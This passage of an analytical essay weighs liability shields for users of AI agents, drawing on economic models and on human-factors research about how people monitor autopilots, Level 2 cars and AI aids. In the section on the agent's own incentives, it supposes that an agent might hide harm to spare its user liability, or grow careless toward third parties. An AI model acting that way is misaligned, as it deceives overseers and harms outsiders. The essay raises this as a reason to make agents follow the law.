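People don't do these calculations at an approval screen, and d isn't fixed, since they usually catch more errors when they look longer. The rule is more useful for identifying which facts matter than for predicting an individual decision. It implies that asking users how often they think their agent errs is as important as asking what they would have to pay.

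### How much of the harm users bear already

The fully liable users in the table are unusual, because most people would not pay for all the harm their agents do even without a shield. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) covers several reasons for this.

Some injured people never collect damages. If Ruth would have to pay for only one harmful message in five, her b is 0.2, the same as the shielded user's in the table. Courts could in principle restore her incentive by multiplying damages by five. The problem is worst for small harms, since few people will spend more on a lawsuit than they have lost. In Shavell's example, a harm of 100 is certain unless the injurer spends 1 on care, which would cut its probability to 1%. If suing costs the victim 200, the victim won't sue, so the injurer takes no care. The $400 error in the table could easily be like this when it falls on an outsider,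 in which case a shield would do little to reduce the user's incentive to take care.

Other users couldn't pay for the harm even if they were fully liable. Someone with $3,000 can't lose more than that, so if the agent might do $90,000 of harm, b is already one-thirtieth before any statute changes it. A cap above $3,000 would make no difference to this user's vigilance. Shavell adds that people in this position have too much incentive to take up risky activities.

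The effect of insurance on care depends on what the insurer can see. An insurer that can see how careful customers are will charge careful ones less, and customers will then take as much care as if they were uninsured. Otherwise, the insurer will usually leave part of the loss with the customer. With AI agents, I expect insurers could easily verify a spending limit or an approval requirement, but not how closely a user reads the three-hundredth draft.

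An insurance policy that leaves Ruth to pay the first $2,500 of any claim gives her the same reason to open the draft as a $2,500 cap on damages, but the wholesaler gets its $9,000 under the policy and only $2,500 under the cap. Shavell's analysis of strict liability makes this a serious objection to caps. If users dislike risk and can't insure, the ideal damages are somewhat less than the harm, because a small reduction lowers users' risk and barely reduces their care. If they can buy fairly priced insurance, that reason disappears and the ideal damages equal the full harm. Anyone proposing a cap to save small firms from ruin should therefore show that those firms can't get insurance.

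### Models of people supervising AI

The checking rule treats the AI system's quality as fixed, but liability also affects how well its developer builds it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models both the developer's choice of quality and the user's decision to check. An expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe course and a risky one that pays better but may harm a client. An AI system recommends one of them, but when it hallucinates, its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to check the recommendation, which exposes some hallucinations and never raises a false alarm. A bad outcome also damages the expert's reputation, regardless of who compensates the client.

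If the expert using the system is liable, she has the right incentive to check, but the developer has no incentive to make the system more accurate, because customers can't see its investment and won't pay extra for it. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the expert's incentive to check is distorted. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the user liable can be the better rule only if it gets the user to check. Otherwise, it is better to give the developer a reason to improve the system.

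In their model too, a liable expert checks only a system of middling reliability, ignoring a very unreliable one and following a very reliable one unchecked. In their numerical illustration, the risky course goes badly 30% of the time and a check exposes 80% of hallucinations. With those values, their formulas imply that a liable expert checks if the system is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time, while an expert who can shift liability to the developer never checks. If an activity is safe enough to be worth doing without advice, the expert follows a favourable recommendation without checking it, whoever is liable. Many of the small purchases people delegate are probably of this kind.

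In the model, a shield can also *increase* checking. When a system is too unreliable for a liable expert to act on, a shielded expert who cares about her reputation may use it and check it. More checking after a reform could therefore mean that people have started delegating riskier work.

If nobody is liable, the user checks as little as they would if the developer were liable, and the developer invests as little in safety as it would if the user were liable. Ruth's statute comes close to this if the wholesaler can't recover from the provider. *Delegation Rights* similarly finds that providers in its model underinvest in safety when platforms or third parties bear some of the harm.

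De Chiara and colleagues also consider a shield that protects only users who check. Such a shield leads to too much checking, some of it done only to shift liability to the developer. If a court can verify that the expert checked but not what she found, an expert with little reputation at stake may discover a hallucination and go ahead anyway. A shield that required Ruth to open every draft would have the same weakness.

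The case for developer liability depends heavily on customers being unable to observe the system's accuracy. If they could, they would pay more for a safer system, and user liability would give both sides the right incentives. The model also assumes that users judge the system's accuracy correctly and that their checks don't get worse with repetition. Both assumptions are doubtful for someone in Ruth's position.

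Obidzinski and Oytana (2022), in *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*, drop the assumption that users judge correctly. Their user buys predictions from an AI manufacturer, overestimates how often they are right, and decides whether to think a decision through before acting. The condition for making that effort resembles the checking rule, except that it subtracts the gain the user expects from going ahead. This makes a full shield worse for vigilance. In their model, a user who bears none of the harm never makes the effort, because thinking the decision through could only lead them to give up a profitable deal.

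Strict liability can therefore fail whichever party bears it. The user stops thinking if the manufacturer bears all the liability. If the user bears it instead, the manufacturer can charge an overconfident user for accuracy the product doesn't have, so it invests too little in making the product accurate. Splitting liability helps, and among the splits that keep the user thinking, the best one gives the manufacturer the largest share.

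A rule based on the manufacturer's negligence usually does better in the model. The manufacturer pays for all the harm if its system falls below a quality standard, and the user pays for all of it if the system meets the standard. The manufacturer therefore meets the standard to avoid liability, and the user, who now expects to be liable, has a full reason to take care. This doesn't support Ruth's shield, because the rule would leave her fully liable whenever her provider had met the standard. The rule also requires someone to set the right standard. If the standard is too low, users get a poor system and don't notice. If it is too high, the manufacturer may ignore it and accept liability, and users will then stop taking care.

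In a later version, *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) let the user choose how much effort to make. She makes less as her share of liability falls and as the system becomes more accurate, and if she overestimates its accuracy, she makes too little even when fully liable. But moving some liability to the manufacturer can make her more careful if she exaggerates how much each improvement adds. In that case she overpays for improvements, and the manufacturer builds a more accurate system than is worth its cost. Sharing liability can reduce that excess, and she watches the less accurate system more closely. Her effort rises overall only if this outweighs the direct effect of her smaller share. Obidzinski and Oytana are also less supportive of a negligence rule here, because a minimum standard can't stop a manufacturer from overinvesting.

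These models show the direction of the incentives, given their assumptions. How strongly people respond is an empirical question, and past changes in liability law offer some evidence.

### The agent's own incentives

All these models assume that an AI system's probability of error is fixed once the developer has built it. But an agent that plans its own actions might behave differently depending on who pays for them. *Law-Following AI 4* (Cullen, 2022) considers an agent that tries to benefit its user and avoid harming them. Such an agent should take into account what its user would have to pay, so making the user liable should help to deter the agent.

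A shield could therefore make a loyal agent less careful about other people. Suppose Ruth's agent could ask the manufacturer about the new packaging before drafting its warning, but asking would delay the warning by a day. Asking serves Ruth's interests if she might owe $9,000. But if she would owe nothing, the agent might reasonably conclude that she would prefer the warning to go out at once.

This would add to any loss of vigilance. In the worked example, a fully liable user who reviews each action lets through $0.60 of expected harm per action. That rises to $2.00 if a shield ends the reviews, and to $4.00 if the agent also becomes twice as likely to do harm. Even a user who noticed the change would not start checking again, because they would bear only a fifth of the harm, and a review would still be worth only $0.56 to them.

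The argument is theoretical, and Cullen thinks it is a poor basis for controlling agents. A capable agent could protect its user from liability by hiding harm instead of avoiding it, and the law on when users are liable for their agents is unsettled. An agent that can predict its user's liability can already judge whether an action breaks the law, so Cullen would have it obey the law directly. Such an agent would have no reason to become careless when its user gained a shield, if the statute only removed the user's duty to pay and did not make the false accusation lawful.

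## How well people monitor autopilots and other reliable systems

The checking rule depends on a catch rate, and the worked examples used an assumed one. Psychologists have measured catch rates since the 1940s, mostly in people watching radar displays, gauges and autopilots. Their results limit how much vigilance a shield could remove. If Ruth would stop twelve of her agent's twenty mistakes in a quarter when fully liable, a shield could let through at most twelve more, or four more if she would have stopped only four.

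### Why attention fades

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators hunting submarines missed signals. In a study published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick round a blank clock face for two hours. Now and then it jumped two steps instead of one, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in each half-hour after that.

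Psychologists call this fall the *vigilance decrement*. *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) describes two explanations for it. One is that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. The other is that people learn that watching is rarely useful and turn their attention to something more rewarding. The threat of a $9,000 bill can't do much to restore mental resources, but it does give people more reason to watch. The moral hazard view can therefore be right only if the second explanation is at least partly right.

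*The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) argues that people cannot sustain perfect attention, however much they need to. Users would therefore miss some AI errors even without a liability shield, but a shield could still lead them to miss more.

Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation tends to leave people with the work they do worst. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. In a passage quoted in *Ironies of automation* (2020), she calls it "impossible for even a highly motivated human being" to keep watching a source of information where very little happens. Taking over is no easier, because unusual situations demand more skill than routine ones.

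Bainbridge also argued that operators can't verify each of the machine's decisions, because a company installs the machine to decide faster or better than they do. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A liability shield that required Ruth to tick a box beside every draft would probably have the same weakness.

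### Watching software while doing something else

Mackworth's volunteers had nothing to do but watch, whereas Ruth repairs bicycles while her agent works. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh put 40 people in a position more like hers. In a simple flight simulation, they steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges. They were supposed to catch any fault the software missed.

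*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the first of the two experiments. Each of the 24 participants completed four half-hour sessions. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, and participants had ten seconds to respond to any that the software missed. For some participants, the software caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute period, and for others it caught nine in every period. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine every ten minutes.

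Participants in both conditions had been similarly good at finding faults by hand. Those with the alternating software were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed after the first 40 minutes. Those with the constant software caught far fewer. When the experimenters switched off the software for the last 20 minutes, the people used to constant software improved but still did worse than the others.

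In the constant condition, some people had seven faults to find every ten minutes and others had two, but the proportions they found did not differ significantly. The checking rule predicts more checking of software that fails three and a half times as often. With 24 people divided among four versions of the software, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but the result suggests that a steady routine, like Ruth's ten uneventful weeks, can dull attention even to fairly poor software.

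The effect seems to have depended on the other tasks. When participants in the 1993 study had only the gauges to watch, they caught faults very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. The instructions may also have contributed, since the experimenters told people to focus on steering and fuel as well as to supervise the software, and someone who does that will miss some faults. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed faults alone cannot prove complacency. They argued that researchers would have to show that people looked at the gauges less often than an ideal observer with the same competing tasks.

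The automation in these experiments also failed far more often than a modern autopilot does. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman tested automation that failed only once in a half-hour session. Among people who had other tasks to do, fewer caught the failure when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. Monitoring therefore declines even when failures are rare. Ruth's agent, which made its serious mistake in week eleven, was more like this automation than like the software that missed two faults every ten minutes.

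### More errors missed, but better results overall

None of these experiments shows how the same people would have done without the software. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, made that comparison with 80 students. Each student completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, keeping a symbol on a moving target while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. Skitka told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

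The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who relied on it caught 59% of those six on average, while students without an aid caught 97%. The misses were omission errors. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Aided students made commission errors by following 3.92 of these six instructions on average, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

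Even so, the aided students gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 against 83.68. The table breaks those totals down. The figures for the two groups of six events come from subtracting the errors and comparing the totals.

| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid missed | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events on which the aid was wrong | 2.08 | About 6 |
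| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students gained about eleven correct responses from the aid and lost about six. If an error on one of the twelve events the aid got wrong did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on one of the other 88, the students were better off without the aid. Ruth's agent may save her from forgetting dozens of orders worth a few dollars each, but one false accusation can still cost someone else $9,000.

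Judging human oversight therefore requires both results. The overall score makes the students look like good supervisors because the aid did so much of the work that their lapses barely affected it. But someone who looked only at the twelve bad events might ban the aid, even though it improved the overall score. Evaluating a liability shield poses the same problem. If agents improve in the year after a shield takes effect, total errors may fall even though users are catching a smaller share of them.

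Overconfidence in the aid doesn't easily explain the missed events. The students thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Their estimate of p in the checking rule was therefore too high, which should have made them check more. Students who believed the aid gave more wrong instructions did make fewer errors of both kinds. But the average student trusted the aid too little and still missed events that almost everyone without it caught.

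Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). This is the finding most relevant to a liability shield, because a statute might also encourage users to feel that someone else is responsible for the outcome. But the students answered the question about responsibility after the flights, so some of them may have been describing what they had just done rather than what caused it. Experiments that manipulate accountability directly can better test whether feeling less responsible causes errors.

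### Instructions, training and experience

A legislature might hope to offset any loss of vigilance by requiring warnings or training. Skitka tested several such measures on 144 other students, some working alone and some in pairs. She told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges, and a second group that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

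None of the interventions reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. Orders to verify, an on-screen reminder and a second crew member had no reliable effect. This experiment therefore provides little support for a liability shield conditional on using an agent that displays "check before approving". It provides more support for specific training, although even the trained students followed more than two of six wrong instructions on average.

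In an influential 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both complacency and automation bias to attention. A person with several tasks shifts attention away from the automated one because it seems to be going well. As long as nothing bad happens, the shift looks justified, and the person pays even less attention to that task. They concluded that both problems affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results suggest a slightly milder conclusion about training, which reduced one kind of error but did not eliminate it.

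Experience can make people worse at monitoring automation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites an earlier study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. It also cites a study of radiologists reading mammograms, in which wrong recommendations from a computer reduced accuracy at every level of experience. The less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the computer, so expertise may help in some settings and not in others.

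The radiology result also complicates the attentional account. Jovchevski and colleagues point to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as reading scans or heart traces. Parasuraman and colleagues had found that people watched gauges well when they had nothing else to do. The findings may differ because seeing that a needle is out of range takes much less judgement than deciding whether a shadow is a tumour. Having Ruth's employee only review drafts might remove the competition for attention, but it would not teach the employee to recognise genuine brake pads.

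Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the *weak* form, which they associate with negligence, people follow the machine without looking at available evidence that contradicts it. In the *strong* form, people see the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Liability seems better suited to preventing the weak form, since it can give Ruth a reason to open the draft. If she opened it, saw that the maker's website showed the new packaging, and still assumed that the agent knew better, the threat of a claim might have less effect.

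### Pilots on watch

Students taking part for course credit have little at stake, so their lapses are weak evidence about people who have good reason to be careful. Airline pilots have much more at stake, yet in 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were so absorbed by a failed indicator light that they didn't notice their aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by making one of the two pilots explicitly responsible for monitoring, which includes calling out as the aircraft approaches certain altitudes.

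Casner and Schooler watched sixteen Boeing 747 pilots monitor an autopilot in a full-motion simulator. The pilots had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, and they knew an experimenter was sitting behind them. They missed 35 of 142 required callouts (25%), and only one pilot made them all.

The pilots' performance did not decline over time, although Mackworth's work suggests it would. The flights averaged only about 16 minutes, but laboratory studies usually find most of the decline within the first 15. The pilots rarely had a long, unbroken watch, because they were also talking to air traffic control or working the equipment. Those interruptions also interfered with their monitoring. They made 82% of callouts when they were free to monitor and 42% when they were doing something else.

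About every two minutes, the experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. When they were not busy with another task, about 43% of their answers had nothing to do with the flight. With the autopilot at its highest setting, they reported off-task thoughts 41% of the time when their role was to monitor and 21% when they were officially flying the aircraft, though both roles mainly involved watching the same automation. Casner and Schooler suggest that the monitoring role may make a pilot feel less involved.

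In an earlier simulator study, *Thoughts in flight*, Casner and Schooler also asked 18 pilots what they were thinking about. With more automation, the pilots thought less about the immediate task and more about planning ahead, as the designers of cockpit automation had hoped. Off-task thoughts made up 21% of answers when the flight was going to plan and 7% when the pilot was missing a required altitude or speed. The level of automation had little effect on how common these thoughts were.

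The pilots also seemed to have some control over when their minds wandered. During approaches, which had gaps between callouts, 84% of their off-task thoughts fell in those gaps and did little harm. During arrivals, when one callout followed another, pilots made 91% of the callouts due just before they reported thinking about the flight, but only 68% of those due just before they reported thinking about something else. Exhausted people would be less likely to time their off-task thoughts so well.

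Counting misses may undervalue human supervisors. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that researchers too readily treat variation in human performance as a defect, when few of their own safety measures would work without it. A pilot whose attention roams may miss a callout but notice a storm that nobody had planned for. Catch rates measured with planted errors leave out such discoveries, including any problem a shop owner spots that no test of her agent covered.

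### Whether higher stakes keep people attentive

Pilots have about as much reason as anyone to monitor well, but they sometimes fail to. American regulations make the captain directly responsible for the aircraft, a serious lapse can end a career, and a crash can kill the crew. When an airliner crashed at San Francisco in 2013, none of the four pilots in the cockpit had noticed in time that it was flying too slowly, although an instrument in front of them showed the speed. Plane & Pilot's *Monitoring What's Going On* describes Northwest Flight 188, which overflew its destination in 2009 while its pilots, distracted by conversation and their laptops, did not answer air traffic control for over an hour. The Federal Aviation Administration revoked both pilots' licences.

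So strong incentives do not guarantee vigilance, but they may still increase it. We can't tell, because nobody has observed comparable pilots flying without them. Studying accidents doesn't show how many lapses the fear of a crash prevented, because it leaves out the flights that went well. The simulator studies do measure how often pilots lapse, but a pilot who misses a callout in a simulator won't die or be sued. The 25% figure is evidence of how skilled professionals monitor under observation, and they might do better or worse on a real flight.

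Pilots are also an imperfect comparison for Ruth because they are already partly protected from the kind of liability that her statute removes. After a crash, passengers and their families usually seek compensation from the airline. But pilots can still lose their licences and be injured or killed, and Ruth faces neither risk. Once the statute removes her liability, she has little reason to stay vigilant beyond her reputation and her conscience.

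A few experiments have varied motivation more directly. Mackworth telephoned some of his volunteers partway through the watch and asked them to do even better, which they did for a while. People improved more when they were told after each signal whether they had caught it. Ruth gets almost no such feedback, since she usually learns that she approved an error only if somebody complains.

The closest laboratory parallel to liability is a 2016 experiment by Michael Esterman and colleagues. Participants began a ten-minute attention task with $18 that they could keep. In one version, they lost a little money for every mistake, and their performance declined over the ten minutes as usual. In the other, they lost all $18 if they made a mistake on one particular target, which always came near the end. Performance declined less in this version, mainly among people who did it second. Earlier work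 by the same group had found that continuous rewards and penalties improved overall performance but did not stop it from declining.

These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the attention view, that stakes make no difference. They also suggest that the form of a penalty matters, and a possible $9,000 claim looks more like the single large loss than the series of small ones. But Ruth had to stay alert for eleven weeks for a claim that might never have come, while Esterman's participants had to stay alert for ten minutes and the costly target always appeared.

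## How drivers behave when they remain fully liable: Level 2 driving

Esterman's participants had $18 at stake for ten minutes, while someone who commutes with Level 2 assistance has far more at stake on every trip. If the car fails to react to a stopped lorry and the driver doesn't notice it, the driver may be sued, prosecuted, injured or killed. Manufacturers warn in manuals and on dashboard displays that the driver remains responsible. Level 2 driving is therefore a good test of how people supervise a machine when nothing shields them from liability.

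Most drivers carry insurance, though, so after a crash they may pay a higher premium rather than the whole loss. Their share of the harm (b in the checking rule) is therefore below 1, even though they remain fully liable under the law.

### A month with a Volvo

Much of the evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Between 2016 and 2019 they lent Volvo S90s to volunteers around Boston for four weeks each and filmed them driving. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system designed to be used with at least one hand on the wheel. After about 90 minutes of training, the volunteers used the car as they would their own.

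IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported that ten of these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. Disengagement meant handling a phone or the car's controls, or taking both hands off the wheel. IIHS later found mistakes in the video coding, had all of the video recoded, and raised the figure to more than three times as likely.

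The corrected figure is less certain than it sounds. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, analysed the same ten drivers again with a slightly broader measure of distraction. The odds of distraction with Pilot Assist were 3.28 times as high in the second fortnight as in the first, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.96 to 11.2, which just includes 1, or no change. There was firmer evidence that drivers took both hands off the wheel more, from 0.5% of their Pilot Assist time in the first fortnight to 6.2% in the second. All these results are based on about 2.6 hours of usable motorway video with the system switched on.

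Reagan and colleagues added 19 more drivers. Volvo's dealers had updated the cars' software twice during the project, so the researchers split the sample into three groups. Group A was the original ten drivers. Group B drove after an update that kept the automatic steering engaged more continuously, and group C drove after a second update that made the hands-on-wheel warnings more insistent. The table shows the share of driving time each group spent on what the researchers called visual-manual activity, such as eating, grooming, holding a phone or pressing buttons.

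| | Usable hours with Pilot Assist | Weeks 1–2, driving unaided | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, driving unaided | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 2.6 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 3.0 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 25.9 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Drivers in Groups A and B at first behaved better with the system on than with it off. By the second two-week period they behaved worse with it on, which looks like automation complacency. Drivers in Group C were distracted for about a third of the time they used Pilot Assist from the beginning.

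These results don't establish that the stronger warnings in group C's cars did nothing or backfired, because group C also drove more on motorways, used the automation more and was trained differently. The researchers stressed the system's limits to groups A and B, while group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that the team couldn't be sure the software explained any of the differences.

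A driver who is distracted a third of the time doesn't necessarily miss a third of the hazards. Group C spent 9% of its driving time holding a phone but only 0.5% manipulating one, and someone holding a phone may still be watching the road. The study included no staged failures, so it didn't measure how often drivers would catch one. The drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. If they saved it for quiet stretches, or switched it on because they wanted to eat, some of the gap between assisted and unaided driving comes from that choice rather than from the system.

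Even when driving unaided, these drivers spent 10% to 19% of the time doing something else with their hands and eyes (see the unaided columns). Legal liability and the risk of a crash at 60 miles an hour did not keep them fully attentive.

### Learning the timing of a reminder

Car makers know that drivers' attention lapses, so most Level 2 systems monitor it. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used such a system as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Tesla's Autopilot engaged and received 3,858 attention reminders, or about one every three miles.

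At that time, Autopilot monitored drivers' attention with a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. When it detected too little, a small icon of two hands appeared on the central screen with a flashing blue light. A driver who did nothing for about 15 seconds usually heard one tone, then two, and then a continuous tone as the car slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Drivers could stop this sequence by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it, without looking at the road. On 126 occasions, the drivers nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

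The drivers got better at responding to reminders before they escalated. Between the first week and the fourth, the number of first-stage reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number that escalated fell by 64%. Mueller and colleagues coded what drivers did during each first-stage reminder and in the ten seconds before and after it. Over the month, the share of that time drivers spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The shares spent looking down or over the shoulder and on things like phones and food each rose by nine points. Drivers reached for the wheel no faster than before, but they let go about a second sooner once the reminder had stopped.

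Drivers also looked away from the road to glance at the screen where the reminder appeared. They were looking at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder, 56% during it, and 74% afterwards. About half the reminders went to people who already had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it hard enough.

The researchers coded only the seconds around reminders, so they can't say whether drivers became less attentive over whole trips. Glance data were missing for about a third of the first-stage reminders, and the study didn't include a comparison with unaided driving.

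Still, these drivers were clearly responding to a penalty. Drivers who ignore the alerts lose Autopilot within a minute for the rest of the trip, which is a nuisance. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, although a single driver accounted for 12 of the 16. The drivers learned to avoid the penalty with the least effort, by doing just enough to satisfy the sensor. A legislature that makes a liability shield conditional on a visible act of supervision should expect users to work out the minimum about as quickly.

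### Better monitoring, and hands-free systems

Resting a knee on the steering wheel is less likely to fool a system that watches the driver's eyes. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers 14 systems from nine manufacturers. Testers hid the driver's face, blocked the camera, looked down, and held a foam block the size of a phone. IIHS rated one system acceptable (Teammate, on the Lexus LS), two marginal and eleven poor. None passed every driver-monitoring test. Seven gave no combined warning, such as a sound and a light together, within 15 seconds of the driver disengaging, and three took no emergency action even when the driver ignored repeated alerts.

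The ratings cover design features, not crashes, and they go out of date quickly. The two Tesla systems, for example, ran software that predated a December 2023 recall. Still, the ratings are roughly what De Chiara and colleagues' model predicts when users carry the liability. Other explanations also fit, since drivers dislike nagging and a strict monitor might lose sales.

Some newer systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as their eyes stay on the road. VDA's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), a report that the German car industry's association commissioned, draws on a road trial around Munich and four simulator studies. It found that when a camera monitored drivers' gaze, they looked at the road at least as much with a hands-free system as with a hands-on one. The association has an interest in that result, and some of the systems were prototypes. If the finding holds up, what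 the car monitors affects drivers' attention more than whether their hands are on the wheel.

Tesla has since loosened its monitoring. In December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the latest version of its supervised driving system would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Drivers remained just as liable as before, and nearly every American state bans texting at the wheel. Comparing footage from before and after the update would come close to the comparison that holds liability fixed and varies only the permission to look away, although the permission came from Tesla rather than the law.

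### Who paid in Tempe and Key Largo

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was the only person in the car, and her only job was to supervise it. The car had an experimental system meant to do all the driving, so it was not a Level 2 car, but Vasquez had the same duty as a Level 2 driver.

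The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Crash investigators found that Vasquez was looking toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone (Bus & Motorcoach News, *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*). Uber had made her task harder. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no standalone safety division.

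Vasquez bore all the criminal liability. Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* that a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

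A Florida jury divided the blame differently in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home through Key Largo with Autopilot on and his foot on the accelerator. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

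The pre-trial ruling, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), gives unusual detail on what a liable driver knew. McGee testified that he had understood that he was responsible for driving safely even with Autopilot on and that the car would not stop for signs or lights. Yet in three months of ownership he had collected 23 "strikeouts", the lockouts that follow ignored warnings. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. On his last trip he had had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

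McGee knew the rule and had met the penalty for inattention many times, but a lockout that a driver can cancel in a few seconds may not deter much. He also seems to have misjudged the risk. According to the plaintiffs, he believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle, and at the trial he admitted, "I trusted the technology too much", as Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025) reported. If so, he resembles the fully liable user in the checking rule who underestimates p. However, the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot.

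In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, responsible for the rest. Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla's appeal was pending in the Eleventh Circuit as of July 2026, the latest update in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

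The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla should have confined Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) replies that none of these was standard in 2019, and that a car that brakes for objects beside the road may brake unnecessarily and be hit from behind. It adds that manufacturers who fear such verdicts will leave out new safety features. The objection is reasonable for braking but less convincing for monitoring, because Tesla's records showed that McGee kept ignoring the warnings, and a longer lockout would have needed no new hardware.

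Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026. The bill would have left drivers with more of the blame, which many people would probably find natural. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 people about hypothetical crashes. Respondents mostly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the driver had become less able to prevent the crash.

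### Whether the penalty was too remote to matter

Liability plainly did not keep these drivers attentive, but as with the pilots, there is no comparison with similar people who were not liable. The IIHS studies compare assisted driving with unaided driving, or early weeks with later ones, and the drivers were liable throughout. Shielded drivers in group C's position might have been distracted for 35% of their time with Pilot Assist, which would mean liability was achieving almost nothing, or for 60%, which would mean it was achieving a great deal.

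Defenders of liability can also object that Level 2 driving is a poor test of whether liability keeps people vigilant, because drivers don't expect to pay for a glance away. Suppose that five seconds on the phone adds a one-in-two-million chance of a crash that would cost the driver $100,000 after insurance. The expected cost is five cents, and reading a message may well be worth more than that. On this account, the drivers were responding sensibly, or at least predictably, to a penalty they were very unlikely to face.

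The Tesla study gives the objection some support, since its drivers adapted within weeks to a penalty that was prompt and nearly certain. But the objection helps the case against a shield less than it seems to, because a shield would remove ordinary liability, which arises only after rare accidents. If that liability is too remote to affect where drivers look, removing it should do little further harm to their attention. The objection shows at most that some other penalty might work better.

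This is less reassuring about Ruth, because removing liability could change her behaviour more than a driver's. A driver shielded from liability, like a pilot, would still have the danger of a crash as a reason to watch.

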